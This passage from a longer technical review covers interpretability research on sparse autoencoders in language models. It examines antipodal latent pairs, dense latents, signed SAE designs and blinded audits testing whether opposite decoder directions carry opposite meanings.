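The score for latent i is the largest product of encoder cosine and decoder cosine between it and any other latent. If two latents have an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.98, the product is 0.93. Opposite decoder vectors alone don't produce a high score, because the product is zero when the encoder vectors are perpendicular. For a score above 0.9, both cosines must exceed 0.9 in absolute value. Random vectors of the same dimension as those in Gemma 2 2B would give scores below 0.01, even after taking the maximum over 16,384 latents.

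Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The score increased strongly with how often a latent fired.

Multiplying two cosines removes their shared sign, so this measure has the same weakness as absolute cosine. Two near-duplicates with cosines of +0.95 and +0.98 would also score 0.93. To rule out near-duplicates, Sun and colleagues found each latent's largest-magnitude encoder and decoder cosines and kept their signs. Scores close to 1 occurred only where both cosines were close to −1. They also point out that keeping two nearly identical latents would be redundant.

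The pattern appeared in JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, including one for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. It also appeared in TopK SAEs that Sun and colleagues trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 11 of GPT-2, so it is not specific to one activation function, layer or model. But both models are small, and neither type of SAE uses the L1 penalty that Dorrell analysed.

Other observations fit the idea of a split axis. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that the two members of a pair never fire together. An efficient SAE would be expected to behave this way, since the outputs of two opposite latents would partly cancel. If the axis is split at the median, each member also fires on at most half of the inputs. According to Dorrell, this matches the dense latents in Sun and colleagues' data, which never fire more than half the time. The pattern is not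 universal, since Sun and colleagues mention earlier reports of latents that fire on more than 50% of tokens. A penalty on the number of active latents discourages such latents less than an L1 penalty does.

Some dense latents have no close partner. The theory also allows for this, because one latent is enough to represent a signal that is usually absent and has only one sign. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress next tokens with a particular first letter, about a fifth of all dense latents in that SAE. The examples they list fire on 11–16% of tokens, and antipodality scores vary widely across all the letter latents.

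If a language model stored many pairs of sparse features in opposite directions, as the toy models did, a sparse autoencoder trained on it should learn many pairs of sparse latents with high scores. Sun and colleagues found that sparse latents have low scores, which suggests that such feature pairs are uncommon in the models they examined. This evidence is weak because a high score also requires the encoders to be opposite. An encoder has to separate its own feature from others that overlap with it, so two latents could have opposite decoders and still score well below 0.9.

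### Removing the dense subspace

Dense latents are hard to interpret, and some researchers have suspected that they are by-products of SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which is the set of all linear combinations of their vectors. Then they removed the part of every activation that lay in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

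The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still had many. If dense latents were an artifact of training, the new SAE should have learned a new set of them. Dense latents evidently depend on something in those particular directions of the residual stream.

The control removed the same number of latents as the dense set, but probably more dimensions, because two opposite latents in the dense set span a single line. This makes the result more striking, since removing fewer dimensions had a larger effect. But the dense directions may also have carried much more of the variation in the activations, as Stolfo and colleagues found that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. A stricter control would have removed equally variable directions.

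Variance alone doesn't seem to explain dense latents. Sun and colleagues found that one antipodal pair lay close to the first principal component, the line along which the activations vary most, with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.75. Most other dense latents lay largely outside the space spanned by the first five components. Making the SAE wider or less sparse neither removed the latents near the first component nor added many more.

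Dense latents also appeared early in training, and their number stayed stable after about the first 100,000 steps. Sun and colleagues also compared layers by measuring the angles between their subspaces of latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens. These subspaces were similar across layers 0–4 and across layers 10–22, while subspaces built from random sparse latents were nearly perpendicular from one layer to the next. Each layer's SAE was trained separately, so the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

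### A real signal and an effect of the constraint

These results support the view that dense latents fire so often because they reflect a real signal in the network. Dorrell's analysis is compatible with this view and suggests that the SAE uses an antipodal pair of latents for one axis because of the non-negativity constraint.

Removing the dense subspace can't test the second explanation, because the SAE would have no signal to split and the dense latents should disappear whatever the reason for their pairing. A better test is to keep the signal and remove the non-negativity constraint. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can also be negative. *AbsTopK*, which proposes such an SAE, likewise attributes the splitting of one axis into separate latents to non-negativity.

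In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues propose that the activations contain a dense, low-dimensional part that matters to the model but doesn't suit a sparse dictionary. To test this, they add a small linear component alongside the SAE to absorb the dense part. This component has no sparsity requirement and can take both positive and negative values along an axis. Finding fewer dense latents when it is present would support the existence of a dense signal, but would not show how much of the change came from allowing negative values.

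Even when a subspace carries a real signal, some pairs of latents in it may not be real units of the network. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points found the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. This is plausible if several dense quantities vary at once, because an SAE can then reconstruct the same subspace from more than one set of axes. Sun and colleagues warn that their own latents may also span the network's dense directions without lining up with them. They suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and their categories cover fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

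## Can one signed latent replace the pair?

If the non-negativity constraint is what splits an axis, an SAE whose latents can go negative should need only one latent for it. Sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend, already worked this way. It represents a data point x as a weighted sum Dz of the columns of a dictionary D, and looks for the dictionary and weights that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

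This L1 penalty, ‖z‖₁, ignores the signs of the weights, so −3 adds as much as +3. In Olshausen and Field's 1996 model of natural images, an entry that represented a light bar on a dark background could be given a negative weight to represent a dark bar on a light one. Hoyer's 2002 version allowed only zero or positive weights, so its entries had to combine "without inverting contrast", in the words of *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021).

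Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every data point, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates the weights in a single pass. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, ICLR 2026) connects the two by showing that one step of a standard optimisation method, starting with all weights at zero, has the form of an SAE encoder. If the weights must be both sparse and non-negative, the encoder's activation function is a form of ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, depending on how the method measures sparsity. Sparsity doesn't require non-negativity, and without that requirement, a limit of k active latents gives the AbsTopK function, which keeps the k values of largest magnitude along with their signs.

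### Keeping the largest magnitudes

Suppose an encoder with five latents produces the values in the first row below, and k is 2.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 2.0 | −3.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| TopK | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| AbsTopK | 2.0 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK drops the strongest signal because it is negative. If the decoder vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and the five values describe the activation exactly, TopK leaves a squared error of 3.5² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 12.45, and AbsTopK leaves 1.41. A TopK SAE could match AbsTopK's error by adding a sixth latent that points opposite to latent 2 and has a value of +3.5, but the two latents would then form an antipodal pair.

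Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. In one example, they fed a model pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and a single AbsTopK latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This shows that a signed latent can separate two contrastive concepts, but one example can't establish how often that happens.

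They also scored the SAEs on six tasks from a standard benchmark at each of the eight layers, for 48 comparisons. AbsTopK came first in 40, tied in one and lost seven. It won at every layer on only two tasks. One measures how well removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession. The other measures whether removing a class's latents harms only the classifier for that class. The wins on these two tasks are less persuasive because an audit questioned the tasks' reliability, which led *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) to leave them out.

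The steering test used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and a higher score here means safer behaviour. Zhu and colleagues steered each model by fixing a latent at a chosen value. They compared this with difference-in-means, which calculates the difference between the average activations on labelled examples with and without a concept.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
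|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 17.0 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 17.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 19.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

AbsTopK leads TopK by 0.4 to 3.1 points, and it beats difference-in-means only at the first of the four layers. Its advantage over TopK is clearer in the side effects. Steering with AbsTopK lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.7 for TopK.

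Neither result depends on being able to steer in both directions. A user can already subtract an ordinary latent's decoder vector from the activations, because that intervention bypasses the ReLU. If AbsTopK steers better, it is probably because training produced more useful axes.

A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage in reconstruction. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of SAE on activations from three language models reading Wikipedia. TopK and AbsTopK each explained 86–89% of the variance and differed by less than one percentage point on every model. Both used k = 50, whereas the benchmark and steering tests in *AbsTopK* used k = 230 for Gemma 2 2B and 256 for Qwen3-4B.

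Hu and colleagues got better results from BiJumpReLU, which gives each latent a positive and a negative threshold and keeps values above the first or below the second. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 97.3% of the variance, compared with 94.9% for the one-sided JumpReLU, and it had the highest average in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tried. Thresholds don't fix how many latents fire, so the improvement may not come from the signs alone.

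Proponents of signed latents argue that a direction and its negation have equal status in activation space, so a one-sided latent imposes an arbitrary orientation. Reversing both a signed latent's decoder vector and the sign of its firing strength leaves the output unchanged, so the vector describes an axis rather than a direction.

### A dead zone with two sides

Wieciech and colleagues built a similar two-sided threshold into the Gated SAE, a non-negative design that separates the decision to fire from the strength of firing. This separation addresses a side effect of the L1 penalty, which pulls firing strengths towards zero and so makes them too small. Their Sign-Aware Gated SAE first measures how far the activation lies from the constant vector c along the latent's decoder vector:

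tᵢ = dᵢ · (x − c)

Leaving out some learned offsets and scales, the latent's firing strength is then

fᵢ = g tᵢ if tᵢ > δ or tᵢ < −δ, and 0 otherwise

The dead zone is the range from −δ to δ, and g is a learned scale. Suppose δ = 1, g = 1, c = 0 and the decoder vector is u. An activation of 0.6u gives a firing strength of 0, 3u gives 3, and −3u gives −3, so one latent covers both directions along u.

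The threshold decides whether the latent fires, but the formula doesn't subtract it from the firing strength. On synthetic data, a signed SAE that did subtract its threshold gave values that were too small, and they had to be multiplied by about 1.25 to fit the true values.

The full design has separate thresholds and scales for the two signs, but Wieciech and colleagues found this unnecessary and recommend a single threshold and a single scale for both. They did need an extra loss to train the gate to fire at the right times. Without it, only about two latents fired per token and 98% were dead, meaning they never fired.

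### How much width a signed latent saves

Suppose the activations contain N features, and a fraction p of them belong to exact antipodal pairs. A non-negative SAE needs one latent for each feature, so its width H equals N. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the (1 − p)N unpaired features and one for each of the pN/2 pairs:

H± = (1 − p)N + pN/2 = H(1 − p/2)

If every feature has an opposite, the width halves. If 10% do, it falls by only 5%, from 32,768 latents to about 31,130.

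In the full design, each signed latent needs three parameters in addition to the d numbers in its decoder vector. The total number of parameters falls only if (1 − p/2)(d + 3) < d, so p must exceed 6/(d + 3). For the models Wieciech and colleagues studied, d is 2,048, so the threshold is about 0.3%. Signed latents can therefore save parameters even when there are very few pairs, though halving the dictionary is justified only if there are very many.

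On synthetic data where every axis could take either sign, a signed SAE matched a non-negative Gated SAE with half as many latents. The data had 128 axes in 512 dimensions. The signed SAE with 128 latents had a mean squared error of 0.00996, the same as the Gated SAE with 256. A Gated SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.01298.

A signed latent can also represent two unrelated features, one with positive values and the other with negative values. If two equally weighted features are never active together and have a cosine c of zero or less, the best single axis loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This loss is zero for an exactly antipodal pair, 5% for a pair with a cosine of −0.9, and 50% for perpendicular features. Training therefore favours pairing features with opposite directions, but it may still pair features that are far from opposite when latents are scarce.

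### Half the width at six sites

Wieciech and colleagues then tested the idea on real activations from the middle layers of two small open models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In each model they used the residual stream and the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP layer (the block that contains the neurons). They compared signed SAEs of 16,384 latents with Gated SAEs of 32,768 and 16,384 latents, at an average of 64 active latents per token. The table shows the signed SAE's score minus the Gated SAE's, averaged over three training runs. R² is the share of variance the reconstruction explains.

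| Site | R² against double width | R² against equal width | Dead latents against double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | +0.017 | −74 points |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | −35 points |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | −54 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | +0.013 | −82 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.006 | −62 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | −41 points |

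The half-width signed SAE reconstructed both MLP outputs better, roughly tied on the residual streams and did slightly worse on attention. At other sparsity levels, its largest deficit was 0.025, on SmolLM3-3B's attention output.

The last column shows that 74% of the double-width Gated SAE's latents were dead on Pythia-1B's MLP output, leaving about 8,600 of its 32,768 in use. The equal-width Gated SAE also had about 8,600 live latents, so doubling the width added almost none. The signed SAE used nearly all of its 16,384 latents. It was therefore the larger dictionary by live latents, and its good reconstruction doesn't imply that half of the features had an opposite. The result is evidence that the signed design wastes fewer latents, but on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream the share of dead latents was 10 percentage points lower in the equal-width Gated SAE than in the signed one.

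Wieciech and colleagues also counted how many latents fired reliably with both signs. In the half-width SAEs, the share ranged from 8% on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream to 77% on its MLP output. They caution that this share doesn't estimate p, because a latent can use its two sides for unrelated features.

Allowing negative values doesn't guarantee a better reconstruction. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, an AbsTopK SAE with 32,768 latents had no dead latents but reached an R² of 0.666, below the Gated SAE's 0.711. The signed gated SAE of the same width reached 0.741. AbsTopK used a different kind of encoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of signs.

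At full width, the signed gated SAE failed on one of the six sites, SmolLM3-3B's residual stream. Its average R² there was −0.006, slightly worse than always predicting the mean activation, while every other SAE design reached at least 0.99. Its worst run had an R² of −4.26.

Unstable threshold learning explains the collapse better than an excess of signed latents does, although Wieciech and colleagues have yet to test every combination of settings. Training kept the thresholds fixed at first, and the collapse typically began within about ten steps of releasing them. No run collapsed when training reset the thresholds of dead latents each time it reinitialised those latents. The half-width SAE was stable on the same site, but its training settings also differed from those of the failed run, and some half-width trial runs collapsed too.

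### Pushing a latent both ways

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the two sides of a signed latent have opposite effects on the model. To test this, Wieciech and colleagues changed a latent's firing strength from fᵢ to a chosen value f*, by adding (f* − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation. They chose seven values from the range that the latent normally takes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. For each one, they recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. The sign-consistency score compares the two extremes:

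score = −corr(Δ₊, Δ₋)

Here Δ₊ is the list of changes after the strongest positive push, Δ₋ is the list after the strongest negative push, and corr is their correlation across the vocabulary. Suppose the positive push changes three tokens by +2, −1 and −1. If the negative push changes them by −2, +1 and +1, the score is +1. If it changes them by the same amounts as the positive push, the score is −1, because both pushes raise the first token and lower the other two.

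| What they pushed | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Signed gated latents | 0.83 overall; 0.52 to 0.97 by site |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, with pushes of matching size | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Near-antipodal pairs of Gated SAE latents, driven in opposition | −0.38 to −0.71 |

For a very small push, any direction should score close to +1, because the model's response is almost linear and reversing the push reverses the response. Random directions scored negative, which shows that these pushes were too large for the response to be almost linear. Pushing either way along a random direction disrupts the model, and the two disruptions are similar. A signed latent's axis behaves differently at the same size of push, possibly because activations normally vary in both directions along it. AbsTopK latents scored about as high, so the effect doesn't depend on the gated design.

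The result for the pairs is more surprising. If two decoder vectors were exactly opposite, pushing along one and then the other would be the same as pushing a signed latent up and then down, so the type of SAE would make no difference to the model. The low scores must therefore come from something else, such as the size of the pushes, the text they were applied to, or how far the pairs are from being exactly opposite.

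Even a small departure from exact opposition could matter. Two unit vectors with a cosine of −0.9 each have a component of length 0.22 in a shared direction. Pushing the activation along either vector moves it the same way in that direction, so if the model is sensitive to that direction, both pushes will change the output similarly.

Two latents with nearly opposite decoder vectors thus don't necessarily produce opposite effects, as a single control would require. Someone who wants to merge such a pair should first push along both vectors and compare the effects. The test covered only 30 pairs from two small models, so it doesn't show that all antipodal pairs behave this way. A high score also doesn't establish opposite meanings, and a blinded audit of the same signed latents rarely found them.

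### When several pairs are active

One latent per pair is easiest to learn when only one pair is active at a time. Wieciech and colleagues tested this using a signed SAE with 16 latents and toy data containing 16 antipodal pairs in a plane. They counted a pair as consolidated if one latent's decoder vector had an absolute cosine similarity of at least about 0.9 with the pair's axis and the latent's sign correctly indicated which of the two features was active.

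When two or more pairs were active together, the SAE consolidated fewer than 5% of them. Some information about the sign survived: the best latent's firing strength had a correlation of about 0.55 with the true value. Doubling the number of latents made the decline faster. Wieciech and colleagues therefore limit their claim of one latent per pair to data with a single active pair, and don't extend it to realistic levels of superposition.

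This is a severe test, because neighboring axes are only about 11° apart on average when 16 of them share a plane. When two are active, their sum can point almost anywhere, including along a third axis. A single signed latent per axis worked well on the synthetic data with 128 axes in 512 dimensions, even though about six axes were active at a time. Co-occurrence alone therefore doesn't prevent consolidation. It becomes a problem when the axes are also crowded, and superposition crowds them to some degree in a language model.

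## Do opposite directions carry opposite meanings?

Some antipodal pairs form a readable contrast, but two general rules about opposite directions fail in the language models that researchers have examined. The first is that antipodal vectors stand for opposite concepts, so a cosine near −1 would reveal a contrast such as high and low. The second is the converse, that contrastive concepts have antipodal vectors, so a search for the vector opposite "happy" would return "sad". Either rule could be true without the other. Wieciech and colleagues introduce their signed latents with an example that fits both, an axis that runs from "pressure too high" to "pressure too low".

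### A blinded audit

People who look at two lists of text and expect a contrast can usually think of one. To guard against this, Wieciech and colleagues ran a blinded audit of their signed latents, whose two sides write in exactly opposite directions. They sampled 150 latents that fired with both signs, 25 from each of their six sites in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and fixed the random seed before looking at any text. For each side of a latent, they collected the eight passages in which it fired most strongly and four picked at random from the others in which it fired. Each passage highlighted the token that activated the latent and included up to 31 tokens before and after it, but did not show how strongly the latent fired.

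Two language models independently judged the passages, in different random orders and with the two sides swapped at random. Each judge first described both sides, then labeled their relationship as coherent opposition, same domain but not opposed, unrelated, or indeterminate. The 150 latents were mixed with three comparison groups of 30 items each.

The judges found coherent opposition in 2 of the 135 signed latents with a consensus label, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. For random pairings the figure was 0%. The most common label was "unrelated", and its share was about the same in every group:

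| What the judges compared | Items | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides of a signed gated latent | 150 | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
| Two latents in a near-antipodal pair from a Gated SAE | 30 | 63% |
| Sides of two different latents, paired at random | 30 | 65% |

Wieciech and colleagues predicted in advance that signed latents would do better than random pairings, but the results did not support this (p = 0.70 and 0.55).

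The near-antipodal pairs are the most direct evidence about opposite directions. Training sometimes packs unrelated features into one signed latent, so unrelated text on a latent's two sides doesn't prove that the network stores unrelated features in opposite directions. An ordinary Gated SAE learns the two vectors of a pair separately, so packing can't explain the 63%. But with only 30 pairs, the audit could easily have missed opposite meanings that occur in a few per cent of pairs.

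The judges were imperfect. Their agreement (κ) was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both correctly labelled all four test items that contained a clear opposition, so they could recognise an obvious contrast. They had more trouble with 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of the same latent, judging these related in only 75% of cases. A latent with one clear meaning should have scored close to 100%.

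Part of the difficulty is that many latents have no obvious meaning. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the signed latents, or roughly 50. Even among these, the two oppositions make up only about 4%.

The audit covered two small models, and larger ones might have more latents with nameable contrasts. The judges also read only the text on which the latents fired. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed the same latents up and down, the two pushes mostly had opposite effects on next-token predictions. The two directions of many of these axes therefore seem to affect the model's output in opposite ways, even though a reader can't name a contrast in the text.

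### Why unrelated features share an axis

Wieciech and colleagues conclude that they should have expected this from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not meaning. Features end up on opposite sides of a latent because they are strongly anticorrelated in the data, and such features only occasionally have a contrast that people would name.

This agrees with the toy models, in which features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. A feature for baseball has at most a few plausible opposites, but thousands of features seldom or never occur with it, such as those for recipes, contract law or Java code. If training pairs features only because they seldom or never occur together, most pairs will be unrelated in meaning, because unrelated features far outnumber opposites. Contrasting concepts may even be less likely to be paired, since a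 passage that mentions heat is more likely than most to mention cold.

Hand-picked examples make the pairs look more meaningful than they are. Before the audit, Wieciech and colleagues inspected the 64 latents with the largest activations at each site. They counted a latent as two-sided if its weaker side peaked at least a third as strongly as its stronger side. At Pythia-1B's attention output, 12 of the 64 were two-sided. One of these, which they call their motivating case, fires positively on sentences about Parent Revolution, an education campaign group, and negatively on media owned by Rupert Murdoch and on product pitches. A latent in SmolLM3-3B fires positively at the ends of sentences in expository prose and negatively in the middle of dialogue.

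Neither pair is opposite in the way high and low pressure are, though both can be described as contrasts. An AI assistant wrote the descriptions knowing which passages belonged to which side. Wieciech and colleagues warn that these examples are selected and unblinded, and the audit is the better guide to what is typical.

### Pairs with a readable contrast

The audit did find a few real contrasts. One latent in Pythia-1B's residual stream fires with one sign on plural nouns for concrete, countable things and with the opposite sign on abstract plural nouns. Both judges described this difference independently, so neither is likely to have imagined it.

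The man/woman latent in *AbsTopK* is weaker evidence, because the test doesn't show what the latent does in other text. The search was also wide, since the SAEs in *AbsTopK* have 16 latents for every dimension of the activation, or 36,864 for Gemma 2 2B. With that many latents, a few could take opposite signs on two given words without representing gender.

Dense latents provide a different kind of contrast, between the two ends of a quantity. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence, so the opposite directions mean something like "near the start" and "far from the start". They projected activations onto each latent's decoder vector, which gives positive and negative values and so covers the whole axis. They counted a latent as a position latent if the rank correlation between this projection and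 the distance was above 0.4 or below -0.4. One paragraph latent didn't react to artificially added line breaks, so it appears to follow real paragraph boundaries.

In one layer 2 pair, one latent fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while the other fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". For many dense latents in the early layers, whether a token is a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent fires, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That category includes proper nouns, which this pair groups with function words, so the pair's contrast doesn't quite match the linguistic one.

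In layer 25, the combined activation of another pair correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair from the activations made the model more certain. This effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the final normalisation step fixed, which suggests that the pair works much like the entropy neurons in GPT-2. But latents like these are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, so a reader who saw only those tokens, as the judges in the audit did, would probably call the two sides unrelated.

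### Pairs whose topics change with the text

Some pairs have a clear meaning within one text and a different one in the next. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Within an antipodal pair, the active latent often switches when the topic changes. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from passages about looking for a buyer. In another, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents because they seem to attach to whatever the current text is about.

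They tested this by steering. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of text and collected the phrases where each latent fired for five or more tokens in a row. The model then wrote one continuation without steering and one steered towards each latent. To steer towards a latent, they removed the part of the activation along the pair, then added that latent at twice its strength in the text. A language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases or the second's, or marked it as unclear.

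Without steering, the continuation may already resemble one latent's phrases. Sun and colleagues therefore counted only the cases in which the judgement changed under steering, and measured how often it changed in the intended direction. If steering had no effect, about half of the changes should be in that direction. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% were, and for one in layer 12, 76.5% were.

The judge then compared the continuations with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the share of unclear judgements rose sharply:

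| Pair | Unclear with phrases from the same text | Unclear with phrases from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, the casino and healthcare example | 4.3% | 71.1% |
| Lowest of the 11 pairs | 2.4% | 53.1% |
| Highest of the 11 pairs | 5.1% | 79.8% |

Some of this rise would probably occur for any latent, because a continuation of a text about casinos is more similar to other phrases from that text than to phrases about healthcare. The steering result is stronger evidence, since both sets of phrases come from the same text and the intervention determines which set the continuation resembles. But the 11 pairs were the best performers, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent represents one abstract property that is hard to put into words.

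If their interpretation is right, the two sides of a pair have opposing roles, as one topic and the other, but not opposite meanings, as with healthcare and a press conference. This would also mean that a label based on a single document can be accurate for that document and wrong everywhere else. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain one of these latents from five examples, examples from the same text produced specific answers, such as childhood trauma or the band Greta Van Fleet. Examples from different texts mostly produced vague ones, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

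### Looking for antonyms in Gemma 2 2B

The converse claim is that latents with opposite meanings have opposite directions. One way to test it is to use Neuronpedia's short automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents to find pairs that represent antonyms, such as "happy" and "sad", and then measure their cosines. For 20 such pairs in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, and similar pairs in layer 20, the average cosine is about the same as for 20 random pairs of latents. This is true of both the encoder and the decoder vectors. When a concept has several latents, the comparison covers every combination. A few antonym pairs have unusual cosines, but antonyms don't consistently have opposite directions.

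As one would expect, the encoder and decoder vectors of the same antonym latent have a high cosine, on average 0.72 in layer 10 and 0.76 in layer 20. The lack of opposition between antonyms therefore does not mean that cosines in these SAEs are generally close to zero.

Searching the other way, from the vectors to the meanings, gives no better match. These are the three most opposed pairs of decoder vectors in each layer:

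| Layer | Cosine | Description of one latent | Description of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in phrases and titles | Measurements and quantities |
| 10 | −0.962 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies and their influence on life |
| 10 | −0.949 | Countries, particularly Canada and China | Critical evaluation or analysis |
| 20 | −0.992 | The beginning of a text | Technical and programming terms |
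| 20 | −0.990 | The beginning of a document or section | Verbs, often in medical or technical contexts |
| 20 | −0.975 | Names of people or entities | Identifiers and structured data |

None of these pairs has opposite meanings, and the rest of the top ten in each layer are like them. For example, one pair in layer 10, with a cosine of −0.920, consists of a baseball feature and a cooking feature.

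However, these descriptions are not very reliable. Sun and colleagues found that near-perfect antipodal pairs in SAEs from the same family consist mostly of dense latents. Many of the latents in the table are therefore probably dense, and a description based on a few strong activations can easily miss what a dense latent tracks. For instance, if one latent in a pair is active near the start of a document and the other is active later, the first could be described as "the beginning of a text" and the second as something arbitrary. The table shows that opposite vectors don't come with opposite descriptions, but the latents in a pair may still track contrasting things.

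Antipodal pairs may also be too rare for most contrastive concepts to have one. In a TopK SAE with about 256,000 latents trained on GPT-4, only 286 latents (about 0.1%) have a cosine below −0.9 with another latent, and only 1,314 (about 0.5%) have one below −0.7. A dictionary this large presumably contains latents for many pairs of opposites, very few of which can be antipodal.

### Subtracting "happy"

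In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the "happy" latent has a different effect from adding the "sad" latent. The two interventions would be the same if the latents' vectors were antipodal. With the prompt "How are you?" and 20 responses for each condition, adding the "sad" latent gave 8 responses that GPT-4o judged to be sad. Subtracting the "happy" latent gave only 2, and 15 responses showed no change in mood. Doing both gave 12 sad responses.

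Subtracting "happy" therefore did little by itself, though it may have strengthened the effect of adding "sad". With 20 responses, the difference between 8 and 12 is too small to be conclusive. Adding both latents at once left 11 of 20 responses unchanged, which suggests their effects partly cancel. Two concepts can evidently counteract each other in the model's output even if their vectors are far from opposite.

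### Opposites in the activations

A network may represent a contrast along one axis even if its SAE has no antipodal pair for it. In layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the activations for 24 generated stories about 12 emotions vary most along a line from pleasant to unpleasant emotions, with "happy" and "sad" far apart. This line accounts for 36% of the variance, and a second line separating "excited" from "calm" accounts for 19%. Psychologists have long described emotions with the same two dimensions.

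This is less surprising given that the stories were chosen to differ in emotion, but it still shows why the choice of vectors matters. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average activation, which removes what "happy" and "sad" have in common, whereas the vectors of two SAE latents can still share that common part.

The best-known argument for such axes is the word analogy that links "man" and "woman" to "king" and "queen". *AbsTopK* cites it as evidence that a vector representing a difference in meaning can be reused across word pairs. If this held exactly, the vector from "man" to "woman" would equal the vector from "king" to "queen", and the four words would form a parallelogram. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) searched for such shapes among SAE features but initially found mostly noise. To find out why, it examined the first layers of Gemma 2 2B, where many features correspond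 to single words. The candidate sets of four were typically far from parallelograms, and the study notes that other researchers had found the same for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen".

The contrast between male and female can therefore point in somewhat different directions for different word pairs. A latent that separates "man" from "woman" won't necessarily separate "king" from "queen" equally well, and one axis may not be enough to represent the whole contrast.

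### What a cosine of −0.95 is worth

Suppose a researcher finds two latents in a non-negative SAE whose decoder vectors have a cosine of −0.95, and hasn't yet looked at any text. Chance can't explain this value in 2,304 dimensions. It also doesn't appear to be just the negative counterpart of a near-duplicate, because in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 10 and 20, no two decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.925, but at least 2 pairs in layer 10 and 10 in layer 20 have one below −0.95.

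Chance would not produce this asymmetry, but we would expect it if the SAE has split single axes into pairs of latents. We can reasonably guess that the two latents in each pair are dense, seldom fire together and cover opposite halves of one signal. The researcher can test this without interpreting the latents, by checking how often each one fires, whether both fire on the same tokens, and whether their encoder vectors are also opposite.

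The cosine is almost no help in judging whether the two latents have opposite meanings. In the blinded audit, opposite directions were hardly more likely than random pairings to have a nameable contrast, and the upper end of the confidence interval was below 5%. A researcher who expects a contrast before reading the examples is therefore likely to invent one. It is safer to describe each latent separately, using passages from many different texts, and to mix in some random pairs as a check. For dense latents, it also makes sense to test quantities a reader wouldn't notice in the passages, such as position in the text or the model's uncertainty.

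We also can't infer anything about a latent's meaning from failing to find an antipodal partner. The layer 20 latent for "happy" doesn't point in nearly the opposite direction from the latent for "sad", but the model clearly represents both concepts.

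## Why can opposite concepts have almost any cosine similarity?

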